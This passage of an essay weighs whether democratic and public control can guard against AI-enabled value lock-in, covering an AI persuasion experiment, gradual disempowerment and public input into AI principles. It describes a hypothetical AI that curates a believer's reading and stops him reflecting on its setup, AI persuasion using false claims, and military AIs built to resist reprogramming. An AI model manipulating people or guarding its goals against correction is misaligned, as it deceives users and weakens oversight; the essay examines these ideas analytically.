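Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that liberal democracy may need certain kinds of stability to survive, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from locking in. AGI could make this urgent by speeding up wars and shifts of power. If major wars came every 50 years and events sped up 100 times, they would come every six months. People who only wanted to live out their lives in peace might have to make their institutions far more stable than today's.

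The same measures could then support permanent control. Forethought's researchers suggest that once governments have set up central enforcement of treaties and constant vetting of important AI systems, extending that stability enormously might take few extra resources. Many people could also have a motive to do so, since MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected could seem as reckless to a liberal who fears fascism as to a fascist who fears liberal democracy.

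MacAskill proposes locking in a process instead of an outcome. He takes the US Constitutional Convention as a model, because it established a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. This is more promising than locking in a list of moral conclusions, but a process isn't neutral, because its designers have to decide who takes part and what counts as a better argument. Those choices could affect the result for a very long time.

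The firm part could still be open to slow revision. Suppose a society reviews a good protection every 20 years, and each review has a 5% chance of ending in a mistaken vote to abolish it. If one vote is enough, the protection has a 36% chance of surviving 20 reviews. If abolition takes two votes in a row, the chance rises to about 96%. But bad rules also last longer. If each review has a 50% chance of ending in a vote to abolish a bad rule, removing it takes 40 years on average when one vote is enough and 120 years when two in a row are needed.

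The extra vote helps only if the reviews don't tend to go wrong for the same reasons. If the same false idea or AI adviser dominated both, the second would add almost nothing. A society could reduce this risk by using different advisers for each review and protecting people who argued against the earlier decision.

### How the proposals compare

The ratings below assume that each proposal works roughly as intended. The most common weakness is competition, because resisting rivals requires either very wide agreement or an enforcer powerful enough to be a danger itself. Some proposals could fill gaps in others. For example, reversible trials could test changes that individuals choose, and expiry clauses could force regular reviews of the institutions that run the trials.

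| Proposal | Notices change | Acts in time | Uses unaltered judgement | Allows commitments | Open to revision | Survives competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods and reversible trials | Only changes people request | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on designing successors | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Expiry and amendment clauses | Partly, at each review | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Only if rivals sign too |
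| AI that stays uncertain about values | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Partly | Yes | Depends on the method | Partly | Doubtful | Only if its AI is dominant |
| Long reflection | Partly | Yes | Partly | Delays the largest | Yes | Only with strong enforcement or wide agreement |
| Viatopia | A goal, without a set method | A goal | A goal | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

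## Can democratic or public control provide the safeguards?

Democratic control can stop a small group from permanently setting everyone else's values, and it gives people regular chances to correct mistakes. It is a much weaker safeguard when a majority wants a permanent change, when AI has shaped what voters want, or when a government no longer needs its citizens. Public control would therefore need other protections, and people would probably have to set these up while governments still depend on their citizens.

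### The case for public checks

A large group is less likely than a small one to share a single fixed aim. Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance of wanting to make a particular value permanent. The chance that a majority would want this is 10% with a single ruler, 2.8% with three rulers, below 0.1% with nine, and almost zero in an electorate of millions.

Elections also let the losers try again. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Carl Shulman explains that democracies tend to avoid coups because each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losing side expects decent treatment and another chance to win. A vote to settle something forever removes that chance, so the losers have much less reason to accept the result. Even a majority that is right therefore has a practical reason not to make its victory permanent.

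Another argument is that people, wise or not, should have a say in decisions that affect them. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes a version of it in "The Silent Consensus" (November 2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He observes that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why they should lose it because a machine is more intelligent.

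This argument supports ordinary elections better than it supports permanent decisions. A rule that lasts 10,000 years affects about 400 generations of 25 years each, and only the first gets to vote on it.

### When the majority wants a permanent change

A large electorate protects a society from unusual opinions, but it makes a change more likely when most people want it. If each person independently has a 60% chance of wanting to make a value permanent, the probability that it happens is 60% under a single ruler and 73% under majority vote in a group of nine. In a large electorate, it is almost certain.

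A vote for complete wireheading would probably fail today, but Hindriks and Douven's survey suggests that a vote to subsidise a pleasure pill might pass. A few years later, the government could ask an electorate of contented users to approve something stronger. Voters might approve every step, even though the first electorate would have rejected the final step.

Requiring a supermajority would help, but it can also trap a society. Suppose it takes two-thirds of voters to adopt a permanent rule and two-thirds to repeal it. The rule passes with 70% support. Fifty years later only 40% support it, but the 60% who oppose it still can't get rid of it. A better arrangement would require two-thirds to make a rule hard to change and only a simple majority to make it easy to change again. This would also make good protections, including the ban on torture, easier to remove, so a society might want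 to keep a short list of exceptions and would have to decide what belongs on it.

### Can AI change what voters want?

AI can already change people's political opinions more than skilled human persuaders can, at least in written conversation and for a short time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first study typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

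| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters had good reasons to try hard, since they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

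The AI seems to persuade better by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

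More information could make people better voters, but only if it is true. How strongly people felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Voters therefore can't be relied on to filter out false claims during a conversation, and much depends on whoever trains and instructs the AI.

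The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes in adults' answers don't last.

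A temporary effect on voters can still produce a permanent rule. Suppose 45% of voters support making some value permanent, and AI systems talk to a fifth of the opponents just before the vote. In the experiments, 48% of people who began as opponents supported the proposal after talking to the AI. At that rate, the campaign would gain about 5.3 percentage points and win with 50.3%. Human persuaders converted at most 34% of opponents, which would leave the campaign at 48.7%. The example overstates the AI's likely effect, because most voters won't agree to a 14-minute conversation and some opponents might have changed their answers anyway. But if the law required a second vote a year later, most of the AI's effect might have disappeared by then, unless the campaign kept talking to people.

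Opposing campaigns could both use AI, and their efforts might roughly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign to limit those companies might have trouble getting equally persuasive help from AI.

The experiments covered ordinary policy questions and one charity, so they don't show that AI can change people's basic values. They also don't show what happens when someone talks to the same system every day for years. The attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured grew over a month of regular conversation, so an AI that people talk to daily might have a more lasting effect than one they encounter only in a survey.

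### People who ask AI to protect their beliefs

Shulman worries that people will choose to have AI persuade them, so that they stay loyal to what they already believe. People like news that flatters their side, though few want a service that openly promises to lie. He notes that the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, or "truth". A believer who found that an honest AI weakened his faith might ask another AI to choose his reading, his company and his emotional support so that he remained a good person by his own standards. One of that AI's first steps might be to stop him thinking about how he had set it up. Neurotechnology might later let him lock the commitment into his brain directly.

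Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that belief-hardening would be less dangerous if people hardened their beliefs in different directions, because plenty of disagreement would remain. That is probably true for a while, but a democracy also needs enough people who can change their minds. If 48% of voters have fixed their loyalty to one party and 48% to another, the remaining 4% decide every election, and neither large group can learn from a government's failures.

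The danger is greater when a government directs the process. Shulman imagines a ruling party that scores officials on a loyalty index and uses AI to raise the scores. Those who rise may sincerely believe whatever the party line says, and they then choose the next version of the system. He compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed after Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top despite thinking the system was terrible in many ways; an effective loyalty programme would have kept out anyone like him.

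Shulman has no complete answer for a regime determined to delude itself. He suggests that researchers publish what they learn about these effects, so that leaders at least don't accidentally fall for their own propaganda. He also suggests that AI companies refuse to supply such regimes. Neither measure would do much about a powerful model that anyone can download.

### Advice that rivals can check

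Shulman is fairly optimistic overall. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding and that people will largely converge on the truth about factual questions. For this to happen, people who distrust one another must be able to verify that an AI is honest. A voter who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, for example, has reason to doubt the answer because OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

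Shulman's solution is for computer scientists on the left and the right to separately train a model to predict events accurately, or take an existing one, and then examine its internal workings to find what it represents as true. If the results from different parties, countries and religions agreed, a voter with no technical knowledge would have a good reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived. Not every voter would have to listen, because even 5% switching sides on such advice could decide many elections.

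The proposal requires a way of reading a model's beliefs that is much more reliable than asking the model. Agreement among the models would also be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same text and shared its mistakes.

Reliable advice would help most with the factual questions about wireheading. Voters could learn from it whether a treatment's effects wear off, how many users later ask to stop, and whether a law that looks temporary would be hard to repeal. It would not settle whether contentment without friendship is a good life. Shulman thinks AI could help with philosophy too, but rival groups have no record of correct predictions to test a moral answer against.

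### When governments no longer need their citizens

All these arguments depend on votes deciding what a government does. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that this will last. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If AI did the work and the fighting, states would lose this reason to treat people well.

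Duvenaud is one of the researchers behind a fuller version of the argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe three ways in which a state depends on people:

- **Taxes.** Most governments need productive citizens to fund them. If AI systems earned most of the income, a government could tax those profits and would gain less from educating people or keeping them content.
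- **Force.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the families they come from risks a mutiny. Automated forces would remove this limit, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and apply laws, and often use their discretion. If AI took over these jobs, the law might become too complicated for citizens to follow or challenge without an AI's help.

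Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. Elections could continue in a state run by AI, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

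Ball agrees that voting is not enough. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), which takes its title from James Madison's phrase for written limits on power, he warns that people can lose power even while they still elect representatives. "The Silent Consensus" explains how this could happen without a coup or a rebellious AI. If a company's AI does almost everything better than its staff, the company gains by removing managers who slow it down. Its competitors then have to do the same, and governments follow. Each decision to delegate makes sense by itself, but together they leave people without control. Ball rejects this future, though he admits that a convincing alternative is hard to describe.

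Duvenaud expects voters to notice, object, and elect politicians who promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but he expects those politicians to find that competition with other countries leaves them no effective way to do it. He also thinks governments might restrict civil liberties because protest had become too effective. Today most people have to go to work, so they can't block roads all day. If 30–40% of the population had nothing else to do, and had AI to help them organise, a government might decide that it couldn't survive unless it stopped them.

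The argument is plausible, but it shows only that governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, not that they would stop. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong. Retired people contribute little labour and no soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when almost nobody's work matters. Democracy may be able to survive after the state stops depending on its citizens, even if it could not have arisen without that dependence, but nobody has good evidence either way.

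The forecast also depends on how quickly AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slowed for a few decades, or governments agreed to slow it, citizens would keep their bargaining power for longer and could use it to negotiate protections.

Safeguards could themselves concentrate power. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account in The Harvard Salient of the lecture behind Ball's essay, reports that he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. His critic objects that this would create a monopoly. Ball's published principles instead favour individual access to AI, laws that strengthen small organisations, and collective action kept as narrow as possible. But the objection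 still applies to anyone who would protect democracy by giving a few institutions control of the most powerful systems.

### Making automated forces obey the law

If soldiers' consciences no longer limit a government, AI would have to limit it instead. Shulman argues that military and police AIs should refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup. They would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, since a would-be dictator could otherwise remove the refusal before giving the order. He wants rival parties to inspect these systems together and a large supermajority to approve their motives.

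This would be deliberate value-hardening to protect democracy. The AI must protect its goals against illegal changes and accept legal ones, so it has to be able to tell them apart. Shulman mentions Latin American crises in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court backed one side or was divided, and the army decided who won. An automated army would face the same choice, and its designers would have settled it years earlier, perhaps without realising. The safest instruction for such a crisis might be to do as little as possible until an election, but even that would favour whoever was in office.

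Shulman also suggests holding elections more often if technology speeds up greatly. If ten years' worth of change happened in one, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth, and a government could use a new technology to entrench itself before voters could respond. He admits political inertia would make this difficult. In the United States it would probably require a constitutional amendment.

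### Asking the public what AI should value

AI developers have tried asking the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training the model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own version, and the public put more weight on impartiality. A small model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias in tests.

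OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult questions and explain their rankings, then compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and rejected or postponed others. These changes to the written rules are less direct evidence of an effect on behaviour than Anthropic's comparison of two trained models.

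Both exercises show that public input is practical, but they didn't give the public control. The company chose the questions, decided how to use the answers and could ignore them. Participants were also judging a chatbot that the company would soon replace, and people might answer differently if they were deciding what an AI should enforce for centuries.

MacAskill told Wiblin in 2026 that a handful of companies decide the character of AI systems that people may entrust with more and more of their decisions. He suggested that several democratic countries could develop advanced AI together and jointly write its constitution. Each country would want to make sure the AI wouldn't help another member's leader seize power, so the AI would probably not be loyal to one person.

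Suppose five countries take part and each has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, compared with 20% for a project run by one of them. But the chance that at least one does is about 67%, so the constitution would have to work with an authoritarian member. In reality, the risks aren't fully independent. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that turned every member authoritarian, the chance of them all becoming authoritarian would be at least 5%, however many countries joined.

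Wiblin objected that an international project might have to shut down its competitors to stay in the lead, which would create the concentration of power that MacAskill fears. MacAskill agreed that there is "a huge tension" and said he mainly prefers an international project to one run by the United States alone. A joint constitution would also give little protection against mistakes that all the members shared.

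### Rules about brains and rules about AI

A few laws and standards already deal with technology that acts on the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later sued Emotiv, which had sold him a headset that records the brain's electrical signals. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. Because the case concerned a device that reads brain activity, the court did not decide how the amendment would apply to one that produces contentment.

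In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. It calls for informed consent, protection of mental privacy, and government regulation of products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and it advises against non-medical use in children. These provisions come closer to addressing wireheading, but they aren't binding. Consent is also a weak protection against a treatment that makes people glad they had it. Requiring consent would stop a government from wireheading people by force, but it wouldn't stop most of a society from choosing it.

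Rules about AI tend to address control or harm instead of permanence. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that tricks voters, but not a parliament that openly instructs an AI to enforce a rule forever.

The companies' own proposals leave a similar gap. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "extremely dystopian" results if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone. On 30 November OpenAI published an essay proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and safeguards that developers must have in place before passing each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT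 Turns 4*, the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

These limits might help people stay in control, but they wouldn't prevent lock-in, because AI of roughly human ability might be enough to enforce it. A government could give such an AI permanent instructions and monitor it perfectly, and the citizens' values could still harden.

### What public control would need added

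Of the six requirements for a safeguard, public control best meets two, allowing commitments and staying open to revision, provided that voters can't abolish their power to revise. Its main weaknesses are that it relies on voters whose judgement may already have changed and on governments that must compete with less democratic rivals.

| Requirement | What public control provides | What it would need |
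|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | A free press and an opposition with reasons to complain, though contented people may ignore them | Long-term studies that compare people's values before and after a technology spreads |
| Act before it is irreversible | Elections every few years | A compulsory delay before any irreversible decision, and more frequent elections if change speeds up |
| Use unaltered judgement | Many independent opinions, unless the same AI has influenced them | Two votes at least a year apart, and AI advice that rival parties have checked |
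| Allow commitments | Laws and treaties | Little more |
| Stay open to revision | Repeal by a later majority | A rule that makes it easier to reopen a question than to close it |
| Survive competition | Alliances between democracies | Treaties that members can verify, and automated forces that refuse illegal orders |

The second vote would work best if some voters had stayed away from the technology. Suppose 70% of adults use a contentment implant by the time of the vote and all of them want to make it compulsory. A simple majority would pass the law. If the law also needed a majority among the 30% who had never used the implant, it could not pass without the agreement of people whose judgement the implant had not altered. But giving non-users a veto means that votes no longer count equally, and people who had refused the implant would tend to be those who already disliked the idea. The veto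 seems justified only for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as making the implant compulsory, and not for decisions about who may choose to have one.

Timing is the most serious practical problem. Citizens can demand joint inspection of military AI, or a delay before permanent decisions, while the government still needs their taxes and cooperation. If Duvenaud is right, the same demands will have much less influence once the government no longer needs either.
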